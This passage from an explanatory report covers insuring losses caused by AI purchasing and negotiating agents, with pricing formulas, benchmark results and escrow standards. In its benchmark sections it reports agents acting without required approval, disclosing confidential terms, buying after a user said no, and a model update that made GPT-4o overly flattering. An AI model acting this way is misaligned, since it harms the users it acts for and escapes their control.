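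Some of the plan's own evidence supports a calmer view. AIUC estimates that reported AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The authors rightly call this data too noisy for firm conclusions. They also think the worst individual losses are getting larger, and a few very large claims can bankrupt an insurer even as the average improves.

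### When every agent fails at once

Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders together, are the hardest problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance every year of losing $450,000 through its agent. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $4.5 million. If the agents' mistakes are unrelated, a year with more than 20 claims would occur less than once in 500 years, so $9 million would nearly always cover a year's claims.

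Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail only when a bad update makes them fail together. If that also has a 1% chance each year, the average annual cost is still $4.5 million. But the insurer would typically pay nothing for decades and then owe $450 million at once. Selling the policy to another 1,000 users of the same model would double that loss. An Aon executive, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error.

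A model update could cause losses at many companies without an obvious breakdown. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update about a week later because the model had become too flattering. A similar change might make thousands of purchasing agents accept suppliers' terms too readily. Many companies can switch to a second model provider during an outage, which Trout and colleagues count as a safeguard. It wouldn't help here, because the first model would still be running and nobody would know to switch.

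Losses can be correlated even when agents don't share a model. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services on which agents run. A single court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable for something they had all been doing. Agents that trade with each other could react to one another's mistakes, as trading programs have done in stock-market crashes.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its false statements, outages and built-in defects. This would protect insurers but could exclude much of what a business wants to insure. If the wholesaler's agent confused cases with single pans because the model misread the order, the exclusion would apply. The wholesaler would then have to seek compensation from the provider and the model developer, whose contracts limit what they owe. Losses caused by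 the model are the most likely to affect many customers, yet neither insurance nor contracts would cover them.

The exclusion would also be hard to apply. An investigator might rerun the order on the bare model, then check the provider's instructions and the data the agent retrieved. If the bare model makes the mistake only sometimes, the result may not show whether the model or the provider's instructions caused the loss. Trout and colleagues accept that, without good logs, the exclusion would only move the argument from the policy to the claim.

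Even at one business, it can be unclear how many losses a single fault has caused. Suppose the agent repeats one misunderstanding in 30 orders, each mistake costs the wholesaler $15,000, and the wholesaler must bear the first $10,000 of every claim. If the orders count as one claim, the insurer pays $440,000 of the $450,000 total, but if they count as 30, it pays only $150,000. Under a policy that instead paid in full up to $100,000 per claim, the wholesaler would want them to count as 30. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. Policies for agents could avoid some of these disputes by stating whether repeated errors with the same cause count as one claim.

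Trout and colleagues suggest a pool in which AI developers would insure each other against losses too large for ordinary insurers, with the government paying above a certain level. US nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs them. A pool gives its members a reason to watch each other, since all of them pay for one member's carelessness. A government guarantee can weaken that incentive if companies get it free, so Trout and colleagues want the government to impose safety requirements, and perhaps charge premiums, in return. They would reserve this support for disasters costing more than about $50 billion, so it would not cover ordinary losses such as those from a week of bad orders.

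### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers faced similar ambiguity over early cyberattacks. Businesses hit by attacks their policies didn't mention argued successfully that anything not excluded was covered, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers then removed cyber coverage from their standard policies and sold it separately.

Clarifying which policies covered cyber losses was slow and expensive. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies after the NotPetya attack of June 2017. The policies excluded acts of war, and Western governments had blamed the attack on Russia, so the insurers refused to pay. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and it settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. By then, Lloyd's had ordered its members to state, from 2020 on, whether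 each policy covered cyber losses. Trout and colleagues want regulators to set a similar deadline for AI.

Separate cyber policies made cover clearer but have left most losses uninsured. Trout and colleagues cite research that insurance pays for only 28% of the loss in an average breach at an insured business, and for between 1% and 10% of cyber losses across the economy. They blame this partly on insurers' reluctance to share data. Several large insurers did not form a company to pool their cyber data until 2021, after a wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) had pushed premiums up sharply.

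Insurers eventually improved some customers' security by requiring measures such as a second login check. A survey of German businesses, published by the insurer Allianz, found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. Some of that gap may exist because careful companies are more likely to buy insurance.

In one respect, agents' mistakes should be easier to insure than cyberattacks. Criminals adapt to defences, and they may attack more often if they know an insurer will pay the ransom. Nobody profits when an agent confuses cases with pans, and publishing how often this happens gives attackers little help. Insurers therefore have fewer security reasons to keep this data secret, though they still have commercial ones.

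### What anaesthetists learned from old claims

The Closed Claims Project in anaesthesia shows that pooled claims data can point to safer practices, in this case better monitoring. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed such practices. This gave doctors a financial reason to change long before any lawsuit.

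According to Trout and colleagues, deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Premiums dropped substantially even though the average payment per successful claim rose. Not all of the improvement was due to the project, but the change in the kinds of claims is what one would expect if doctors were catching the problems the project had identified.

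A similar project for agents might find that confusion over units causes many of the largest purchasing losses, and insurers could then offer a discount to businesses whose ordering software checks units. The project would have to work much faster, though. Medical claims that took five years to close were still useful because patients' need for oxygen has not changed since 1985, but a five-year-old claim about an agent would describe a model that almost nobody still used. The lessons most likely to last concern the systems around the model, such as which credentials the agent held and whether anyone could cancel the order. To learn about the models themselves, insurers would need to share open claims and near misses within weeks, when their customers might still be facing lawsuits over those incidents.

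## How can the risk of one delegated task be priced?

An insurer can price a task if it can estimate how likely the agent is to cause a loss, how large the loss would be and how much of it the policy would pay. Xu and colleagues propose doing this through trace-economic underwriting, which rates an agent using records of its work on similar jobs for similar customers. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but most of the inputs are still guesses because insurers have so few claims to learn from.

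### Why the price belongs to a task and not a model

Xu and colleagues price an episode, which consists of one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did. A price for using a model would have to average very different losses. Deleting the wrong table in a test database wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while the same mistake in a bank's live records could cost millions.

One test of the idea used a simulated portfolio with four types of customer. The average assets at stake ranged from $2,000, for businesses whose agents mostly look things up, to $250,000, for those whose agents run financial operations. A single price for everyone overcharged the low-exposure customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode and undercharged the financial ones by up to $55,000. The amounts mean little, because $17,000 is an unrealistic price for insuring one document search, but the direction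 of the errors is plausible. Each time overcharged customers left, the price for the rest would have to rise.

The episode must also belong to a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task with limited tools and permissions. If the kitchenware wholesaler's agent only reorders stock from approved suppliers, an insurer can compare its next order with a few thousand past ones. An agent that is allowed to do anything leaves few comparable records. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past episodes an insurer needs grows with the number of features needed to describe a trace, and a narrow role keeps that number manageable.

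Because an insurer can't read a task's trace before the agent acts, this scheme bases the premium on past traces from the same role. The live trace is used only to decide whether to stop the agent for a check.

### Scoring each action

The method scores every action on five features:

- Irreversibility, or how hard the action is to undo.
- Blast radius, or how many files, records or outsiders it affects.
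- Uncertainty about whether it is the right action.
- Timing, or where it falls in the task.
- Attribution, or how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss.

The score is irreversibility multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four factors. Adding irreversibility instead would make an agent that searched 50,000 files look dangerous because of its blast radius alone. With multiplication, the search scores zero because it changes nothing, so its irreversibility is zero.

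In one worked case, a coding agent repairs how a program reads dates and then converts a live database. Eight of its ten actions (six reads, a test run and a final check) score zero. The conversion has an irreversibility of 0.9, which is multiplied by the sum of its other features, 0.69, to give a score of 0.62. With the same 0.69, a change to a file with a saved earlier version would score only 0.07, because its irreversibility is 0.1. The session score combines the average action with the worst ones, so that eight harmless steps don't hide one dangerous step. Another formula turns the session score into a probability of failure, here 22%.

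Of the five features, irreversibility matters most for ranking tasks by risk. In simulation, the rank correlation between estimated and true risk (1 would be a perfect ordering) was 0.948 with all five and 0.751 without irreversibility. Leaving out attribution raised it slightly, to 0.955. That makes sense, because good logs make a loss easier to prove but don't make the agent more likely to cause one.

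The multiplication also gives reading confidential records a score of zero, even though 93% of the 10,037 security incidents that Xu and colleagues used to check their categories involved exposed private information. The method would count a leak only if the agent later sent the records somewhere, which is treated as a separate action.

### The expected claim

The expected claim, L, is what the insurer would pay on average for one task:

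L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Suppose the wholesaler insures one large stock order. The values below are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Probability that the task leads to a claim | 0.02 |
| v | Attribution, a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused the loss | 0.9 |
| ρ | Share of the insured loss that the user keeps | 0.1 |
| S | Severity, the size of the loss if there is one | $10,000 (90% of losses) or $200,000 (10%) |
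| D | Deductible, the first part of any loss, which the user bears | $5,000 |
| C | Limit on the insured part of a loss | $100,000 |
| E[ ] | Average over the possible severities | |

After the deductible, the smaller loss leaves $5,000 to insure. The larger one leaves $195,000, which the limit reduces to $100,000. The average insured loss is therefore 0.9 × $5,000 + 0.1 × $100,000, or $14,500. Multiplying this by 0.02, 0.9 and 0.9 gives an expected claim of about $235.

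More than two-thirds of the expected claim comes from the rare large loss. If large losses made up 20% of all losses instead of 10%, the expected claim would rise to about $389. An insurer that has seen only a handful of losses can't tell which share is right.

By the same calculation, a human review is worth paying for if it reduces expected claims by more than it costs. A $50 review that halves the probability of a claim saves about $117 in expected claims, so the insurer should want it. For an order with a claim probability below about 0.85%, the same review would cost more than it saved.

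This test counts only the insurer's savings. The average total loss on the order is 0.02 × $29,000, or $580, of which the wholesaler bears about $345. Halving the probability also saves the wholesaler about $173. A $150 review would fail the insurer's test even though it would reduce their combined average loss by $290, so a policy that lets the insurer alone decide would lead to too few reviews.

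A premium has to exceed the expected claim, because the insurer needs money for bad years. Xu and colleagues add a charge based on CVaR95, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For this order, the worst 5% includes every claim, so CVaR95 is $235 ÷ 0.05, or about $4,700. With the settings from their database example (a 5% margin, 30% of CVaR95 and $50 for administration), the premium is about $1,700, seven times the expected claim. Few wholesalers would pay that for one order. In the simulations, premiums with the 30% charge covered claims and costs in only 23.8% of periods. Charging all of CVaR95 raised that to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

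### What the reported results measure

Pricing by episode cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 on the simulated portfolio. The error is the gap between the price and a "true" loss supplied by the simulation. For each episode, the program drew a hidden probability of failure, generated the agent's actions from it, and multiplied that probability by an assumed average severity to get the "true" loss. The method then estimated this loss from the actions. A small error shows that the method can recover a pattern built into the simulation. If real losses were ten times the assumed size, the price and the "true" loss would both be too low by a factor of ten, and the reported error would still be $569.

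An expert reviewed the labels on 300 traces from real coding agents and accepted 295 unchanged, which gives the labels some support. However, the suggested answers were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. The reviewer fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Even a label that the reviewer considered reasonable may differ from what an insurer would have paid.

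The test of reviews used 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks for agents. Reviewing only the tasks where the expected saving exceeded the cost of review meant reviewing 18.8% of tasks and reduced CVaR95 by 72%, to about $3,070. Reviewing every deletion, database command and financial action covered more tasks, 25.7%, but left CVaR95 at $5,018. The agents' actions were real, but the customers, the dollar losses and the share of each loss that a review would prevent were assumptions generated by rules. The comparison reasonably supports choosing reviews by expected saving, but the 72% figure depends on those assumptions.

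The score did worst in its most realistic test, reaching an AUC of 0.637 on 5,000 coding runs whose success or failure was known. This means it would rate a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one 63.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network trained on the same runs reached 0.676, so the score is only slightly less accurate, and a claims adjuster can check the reasons for its ratings. But both are weak predictors, and a failed coding task often causes no financial loss. In customer service, the relationship between score and failure can even reverse, because an agent may fail by doing too little.

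### Why more customers don't dilute a shared fault

Insurance works because unrelated losses average out. The claim on one order like the wholesaler's has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of about $3,700. The standard deviation of the average claim over N unrelated orders is that figure divided by the square root of N, or about $370 for 100 orders and $37 for 10,000.

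Now suppose all the orders depend on one model, and there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that raises each order's claim probability from 2% to 50%. The expected claim per order would then jump from $235 to about $5,870. The variance of the average claim (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

variance of the average = s² ÷ N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

Here s² is the variance of a single claim given whether the fault has occurred, q is the probability of the fault, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average claims without and with it. The first part comes from chance variation in individual orders and shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second comes from whether the fault occurs, which is a single event shared by all orders, so covering more orders doesn't reduce it. In this example, the second part alone leaves a standard deviation of about $560, more than twice the ordinary expected claim.

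With 10,000 orders, the insurer would expect to pay about $2.3 million without the fault and $59 million with it. Unless it has close to $59 million available, it has about a 1% chance of going bankrupt. The proof that past traces can support a price also assumes that episodes are independent, so a shared fault undermines both the price estimate and the pool.

### How often agents spend money badly

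Any value of p has to start from how often agents make mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested each of 12 recent models on 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models made payment or budget errors in 0% to 35% of tasks, depending on the model. The three best, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, made no such errors and failed one task each.

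When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company, paid all nine. The price of the risk clearly has to depend partly on which model is used, though Xu and colleagues are right that the model's name isn't enough to set it.

Even the perfect scores are consistent with a wide range of prices, because an agent with a true error rate of 2%, the figure in the wholesaler's example, would complete 80 tasks without an error about one time in five. The error rate also doesn't measure severity, and the errors here were tiny. Sonnet failed one task by paying an extra tenth of a cent, and still spent less on data than Opus, which passed.

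More agents fell for fraudulent websites. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites and tested agents running on six models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones. The agents completed the harmful step on 11% to 35% of the sites, and were more likely to pay than to hand over passwords. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of the scam sites. A one-sentence warning reduced the losses but also made agents abandon more purchases from honest shops.

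These rates apply to an agent that has already reached a scam site. If one purchase in 1,000 led to such a site, a failure rate of 11% to 35% would add 0.011 to 0.035 percentage points to the probability of a loss on an ordinary purchase. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents reach these sites.

Plain shopping mistakes are more common, at least in weaker models. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), eight models that anyone can download filled a shopping basket exactly right in 30% to 57% of trials. Some bought too much and others stopped too early, which would rarely lead to a claim. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the newest models of that time almost never broke a clear instruction. But when the best product's only advantage was a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude 4.0 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.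 *ShopSimulator* (2026) examined failed runs by Claude 4 Sonnet. In nearly 80% of its errors at the moment of purchase, the model bought without confirming the details or after the user had said no, much like the agent that bought the shirt.

### How often agents negotiate badly

Older models sometimes agreed to prices their users couldn't afford. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models haggle over real products, and buyers' agents exceeded the budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases. Some paid more than the list price, often after revealing a generous budget to the seller.

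Stronger models rarely make deals that lose money outright. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply negotiations between agents, without the approval steps a real company would add. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Software that calculates the profit before signing could stop most of these contracts, so an insurer could reasonably require it for a weaker model.

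An agent can also reach a profitable deal by breaking its instructions. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 downloadable models on jobs such as disputing a bill, with limits on what the agent could accept or reveal. In 48% of the agreements reached, the agent accepted terms below the user's limit, acted without a required approval or disclosed something confidential. Agents acted without approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model. These rates are probably too high for the strongest commercial models, which weren't tested.

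These negotiations were all simulated, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In parallel runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants nevertheless rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. A buyer who never notices overpaying won't make a claim, so even a complete record of claims would understate how often agents buy badly.

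## Can protection be built into the transaction itself?

Protection can be partly built into the transaction. The parties can set money aside before the agent acts and agree on what will release it, so that a user with a good claim doesn't have to sue. This works best when failure is easy to recognise, because if somebody has to judge the quality of the agent's work, that review can cost more than the work itself.

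### Money set aside in advance

A city that hires a contractor to build a school usually asks for a performance bond. The contractor pays a fee to a surety company, which promises the city that it will get the school finished or cover the city's losses from its own money, up to a fixed sum. If the city declares that the contractor has failed, the surety investigates, and a court or arbitrator settles any dispute between them. If the surety pays, it can recover the money from the contractor, whereas an ordinary insurer usually can't recover a payout from its own customer.

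Online marketplaces often use escrow, in which a third party holds money and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. The marketplace keeps the buyer's payment until the buyer confirms delivery or a deadline passes without a complaint. If the buyer complains, the marketplace's staff decide who gets the money, usually from photographs and tracking records.

In futures markets, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees each side's payments to the other. Both sides deposit money, called margin, with the clearing house. It compares every position with the market price at least once a day and asks the losing side for more margin. If a trader doesn't pay on time, the clearing house can close the position and take what it is owed from the margin.

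Some of an agent's mistakes are much easier to recognise than others. A ticket for the wrong date is nearly as obvious as a missed payment, which the clearing house can recognise at once. Whether an advertising campaign is dull is harder to judge than whether a wall is badly built, and experts may argue about the wall for months.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow, collateral and underwriting in one set of rules for agents' jobs. Fortune (2026) reported its release in April. Hua, Peng and their colleagues come from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia, Stanford and two companies that could profit from the standard: t54, which sells risk checks for agents' payments, and Virtuals, which runs an escrow system for agents that hire each other.

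Each job starts with an agreement that the user's side and the provider both sign. It sets out the task, price, deadlines and test for success. Every later step must refer to a digital fingerprint of this agreement, so neither side can substitute a different version.

The provider's fee goes into escrow. When the provider delivers, an evaluator checks the result against the agreement, and the escrow pays the provider or refunds the user. This is enough protection for a job like a report or a set of slides, where the user's main risk is paying for something useless.

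If the travel start-up charged $50 to arrange the family's holiday, escrow would protect only that $50. The other $5,000 would go to airlines and hotels before anyone could check the whole trip, and escrow could not get it back.

The standard therefore has a separate track for funds that the user must release before the result can be checked. An underwriter examines the job, quotes a premium and may ask the provider for collateral, which the provider forfeits if the job fails in specified ways. If the user pays the premium and the provider posts any required collateral, the underwriter covers the failures listed in the policy, up to a limit. If either refuses, the job stops unless the user signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

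Someone then has to approve the release of the funds. When a person deals directly with the provider, either that person or the underwriter can approve it. When an assistant agent acts for the person, the assistant must approve it, along with either the person or the underwriter. The assistant and the underwriter can therefore release the money without consulting the person again. That is reasonable for losses the underwriter would have to pay, but the policy may not cover every way the job could go wrong.

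The user still has to sign for each job of this kind, either to pay the premium or to accept the risk. This makes the standard awkward for the purchases people most want to delegate. A standing policy with a monthly premium would be more convenient, but the underwriter would have to price jobs it hadn't seen.

### Ten dollars to exchange

In Hua, Peng and colleagues' example, a user, Andy, wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars by a deadline. His assistant offers a $0.50 fee, the provider asks for $2, and they agree on $2, which goes into escrow. The underwriter quotes a $0.20 premium and asks the provider for $1 of collateral. Once Andy has paid and the provider has posted the collateral, the $10 is released. The provider exchanges it through a bank and submits the receipt, which the evaluator compares with the agreement.

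The table shows what each of them gains or loses, leaving aside the provider's own costs.

| Result | Andy | Provider | Underwriter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The exchange succeeds | Pays $2.20 and gets his Canadian dollars | Earns $2 and gets its collateral back | Earns $0.20 |
| The $10 is lost, and the policy covers it | Gets back the $10 and the fee, so loses $0.20 | Loses $1 and earns nothing | Pays $9, so loses $8.80 |
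| The $10 is lost, and Andy had no cover | Gets back the fee but loses $10 | Earns nothing | Not involved |

The underwriter has $9 at risk because the provider covers the first dollar. A $0.20 premium therefore breaks even if about 2.2% of such jobs fail, before the underwriter pays for staff or the evaluator. At that failure rate, Andy would lose about $0.22 on average without cover, so the policy saves him only two cents. His premium mainly buys protection from the small chance of losing all $10.

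Nobody would pay $2.20 to change $10, but the collateral would be a burden on larger jobs too. Suppose the kitchenware wholesaler's provider had to post 10% of every $20,000 order. With 30 orders open at once, it would have $60,000 tied up in collateral, as much as the wholesaler pays it in a year. A large provider could set aside that much more easily than a small one, even if the small one had the better agent.

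As with a signed mandate, Andy would have no claim if his assistant had written the wrong currency into the agreement.

### A simulated market

Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half involved less than about $55 of the user's money, while a few involved thousands. The average probability of failure was 15%, far above the 2.2% at which Andy's premium breaks even. At 15%, the same cover would cost him at least $1.35. The researchers invented the failure rates to stress-test the rules and don't present them as estimates of how often real agents fail.

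The simulated underwriter set its premium with this formula:

premium = p × (1 − c) × M × (1 + λ)

Here M is the amount the user releases, p is the underwriter's estimate of the probability of failure, and c, which rises with p, is the share of M the provider must post as collateral. The loading, λ, is an extra charge for costs and profit. Users bought cover when their own rough estimate of the expected loss was higher than the premium.

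With perfect estimates of p, raising the loading from 0 to 1, which doubles the premium, reduced the share of jobs with cover from 44.6% to 12.6%. Users' losses were 61% lower than in a market without underwriting when the loading was 0, and 24% lower when it was 1. How sharply demand falls depends on the assumptions, and by default these users were indifferent to risk. Real people often pay more than their expected loss to avoid a disaster, so their demand might fall less.

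The larger problem is that the measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums. A user who pays $20 for cover counts as having lost nothing, whether they make a successful claim or never need to claim. With no loading, users as a group pay the underwriter what they can expect to get back from it, so their average saving on covered jobs comes from the providers' collateral. At a loading of 1, covered users lose money on average unless the collateral covers more than half of the job. Hua, Peng and colleagues conclude that even expensive underwriting gives "net user protection", but a measure that excludes premiums can't show that. The cover may still be worth buying for someone who couldn't afford the loss.

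The paper also concludes from the underwriter's final balance, which was −1,412 with no loading, that a fair premium can't cover the rare large losses. Its own equations don't support this. On each covered job, the underwriter receives p × (1 − c) × M and has a probability p of paying (1 − c) × M. With perfect estimates, the premium equals the expected payout, so the underwriter's expected return is zero however many jobs it covers and whichever users buy.

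The deficit came from a single run with a fixed random seed, and another seed could have produced a surplus. Job sizes varied so much that the largest of 5,000 would typically exceed $3,000, and one failure of that size could account for the whole deficit. The run therefore doesn't prove that underwriters need a loading, although real ones do.

Failures fell by between 12% and 23%, depending on the loading, partly because fewer jobs went ahead. In the simulation, a provider had a 90% chance of posting collateral when the amount was negligible, falling to 10% when it equalled the whole job. If the provider refused, the user cancelled half the time. Under these rules, users cancel 5% of the jobs that need almost no collateral and 45% of those that need the full amount. A cancelled exchange can't fail, but it also leaves Andy without his Canadian dollars, which the simulation doesn't count as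 a loss.

Some of the reduction reflects useful screening, since riskier jobs need more collateral and users cancel more of them. But the simulation keeps a provider's chance of failure the same however much collateral it posts. That leaves out the best argument for collateral, which is that a provider with its own money at stake will take more care.

When the simulated underwriter missed every risk, it estimated the probability of failure as zero and charged nothing, so 82% of jobs had cover. Under settings like these, users' losses fell by as much as 91%, while the underwriter's balance fell to −67,483. The simulation let it keep paying claims after its money ran out.

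### Who decides that the agent failed?

The simulation also assumed that everyone learns the true result of each job at no cost. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) argue in *RAILS* that a way to establish that result is missing, because escrow and underwriting both depend on a judgement that neither produces. In one of their examples, much like the family's, a travel agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong week, and only a comparison with the request reveals the mistake.

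A draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), gives that power to a single evaluator for each job. It shares an author with the Agentic Risk Standard. The client puts the payment in escrow, the provider submits the work, and only the evaluator can then approve or reject it, with no appeal. The client can be the evaluator, which suits a company using its own agents but lets a dishonest client take the work and refuse to pay. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can get a refund even if the work was good.

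Another problem is that the accompanying code can pay the evaluator a percentage of the budget for approving a job but pays nothing for rejecting one. An evaluator paid this way has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants repeat business.

*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payment and escrow systems for agents, tested the ERC-8183 escrow on document tasks with answers that a program could check. The escrow paid for all 12 pieces of bad work and only 8 of 16 pieces of good work. The test deliberately included evaluators that approved bad work or stayed silent, so these figures don't predict how often this would happen in practice, but they show that an escrow can follow its rules perfectly and still pay for bad work. When an automatic check replaced the evaluator's opinion, the escrow paid for none of the bad work. When the provider could also start the check,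 the escrow paid for all the good work.

No such check exists for a hotel that is "close to the beach" or a campaign meant to be lively. A human evaluator paid $30 an hour would use up Andy's $2 fee in four minutes. Half an hour of their time would cost $15, which is easy to justify for a $5,000 holiday. A team testing an evaluation service reported on the *ERC-8183* discussion thread that it had replaced its percentage fee with a fixed one because of small jobs. A percentage of $2 would hardly pay for any checking, but a fixed fee takes a large share of a small budget.

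An AI model can judge small jobs cheaply, but not very reliably. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan note that these judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own, and that the wording of the work can manipulate them. Using several judges helps less if they all run on the same model.

Evaluators can also be dishonest. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes providers that bribe an evaluator or secretly control it. One remedy is to make evaluators post a stake that they lose for misconduct, and to assign them at random so that nobody can choose a friendly one. A developer on the *ERC-8183* thread pointed out that the stake has to be worth more than the evaluator could gain by cheating. That is a small sum for a $50 report, but for one of the wholesaler's $20,000 orders, the evaluator might have to lock up a comparable amount and would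 expect payment for doing so. Somebody also has to decide whether the evaluator was wrong, so the transaction still depends on a trustworthy judge and now costs more.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, who work for Evolutionairy AI, propose a neutral clearing service that combines automatic checks, AI judges and human arbitrators. Its main rule is that no significant payment may depend on evidence weaker than the parties agreed to accept. In Andy's case, the parties might require a bank receipt rather than the agent's own report. This would prevent some bad payments, but it wouldn't settle disputes over taste.

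### Promises that a program can check

Another approach covers only failures that can be identified without judgement. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a provider makes specific promises about its agent and backs each one with a deposit. The provider might promise that the agent will pay only approved merchants or never delete anything without permission. The deposit sits in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that neither side can alter.

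While the agent works, the system records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. A user who thinks the agent has broken a promise files a claim and posts a bond, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider then has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins automatically. This is an improvement for customers whose evidence is in the provider's logs, because the provider can't win by withholding them.

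In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. Many of the violations it missed depended on something the user had said in conversation, such as giving permission, which the logs didn't record in a form that a program could check. Making the agents record such things explicitly raised detection to 79.8%. The system also reported violations in 6.7% of the runs that had none, and in 7.4% with the better records. At the lower rate, a provider with 1,000 well-behaved sessions could face about 67 undeserved payouts if every user claimed.

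The payout is a fixed sum, however much the user lost. Suppose the wholesaler's provider promises that no order will exceed 2,000 pans, deposits $100,000, and sets the payout at $10,000. The order for 12,000 pans would break the promise, but the wholesaler would recover only $10,000 of its $900,000 loss. If a faulty update caused the same mistake for 30 customers, the deposit would pay the first ten, and the rest would have to wait for the provider to add more money.

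A small deposit may still be worth having if there is nobody to sue. Legal Theory Blog's *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Eric Alston, a legal scholar at the University of Wyoming, for automatic penalties paid from bonds posted in advance. The penalties would apply when harm comes from many agents interacting or when the person behind an agent is anonymous, broke or out of the courts' reach. The supplier whose records an unknown agent overwrites faces this problem. But an anonymous operator will post a bond only if it has to do so to get something it needs, such as access to a marketplace.

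### What people use today

No underwriter appears to have covered a real job under the Agentic Risk Standard yet. According to HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, t54 offers risk scoring and a credit line for agents. The scoring helps a developer avoid untrustworthy sellers and the credit line helps pay for purchases, but neither compensates a user after a bad purchase.

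Escrow has gone further. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) traces payments on the Base blockchain into the escrow that Virtuals runs for its agents, and counts 669 customer-feedback records with a payment reference. This shows real use on a small scale, but not whether the work was any good. World Chain, another blockchain, adopted ERC-8183 in March 2026. It can restrict the evaluator's role to people who have proved they are human, according to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*. This keeps out fake accounts, but a human evaluator can still be careless or take a bribe.

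Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues ran their system on Base with 16 test claims, which showed that the software worked but involved no real customers. Other networks already use deposits. Olas keeps a registry of agent services backed by bonds, and Kleros selects jurors for disputes in proportion to the money they have staked. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards, including Olas and ERC-8183, and found that seven partly guaranteed they would accept only work that met the agreed requirements, while five offered no such guarantee. A developer quoted in CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* complained that nobody verifies the work, only the payment.

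## Who should bear the loss, and who should write the rule?

Most proposals start from the principle that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Wagman offers it as one way to divide the cost of agents' mistakes, and wants the division settled in advance. The principle often points clearly to one party, but which party depends on the mistake.

### The cheapest preventer

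The idea comes from the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Lawmakers can make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay without working out the right precaution themselves, because that party will then take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 has the wrong dates and each mistake costs $2,000, an average of $2 per trip. The provider could spend one cent per trip to have its software compare the dates with the request. A family could check them in five minutes, or $1.67 of its time at $20 an hour. The airline could phone every buyer for $4, which is more than the mistakes cost. If the provider has to pay for wrong dates, it will install the one-cent check and nobody else will need to check the dates.

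The provider should therefore pay for the flights in Wagman's holiday example if the family gave the right dates. If the family typed the wrong ones, they should bear the loss, because nobody else could easily have known.

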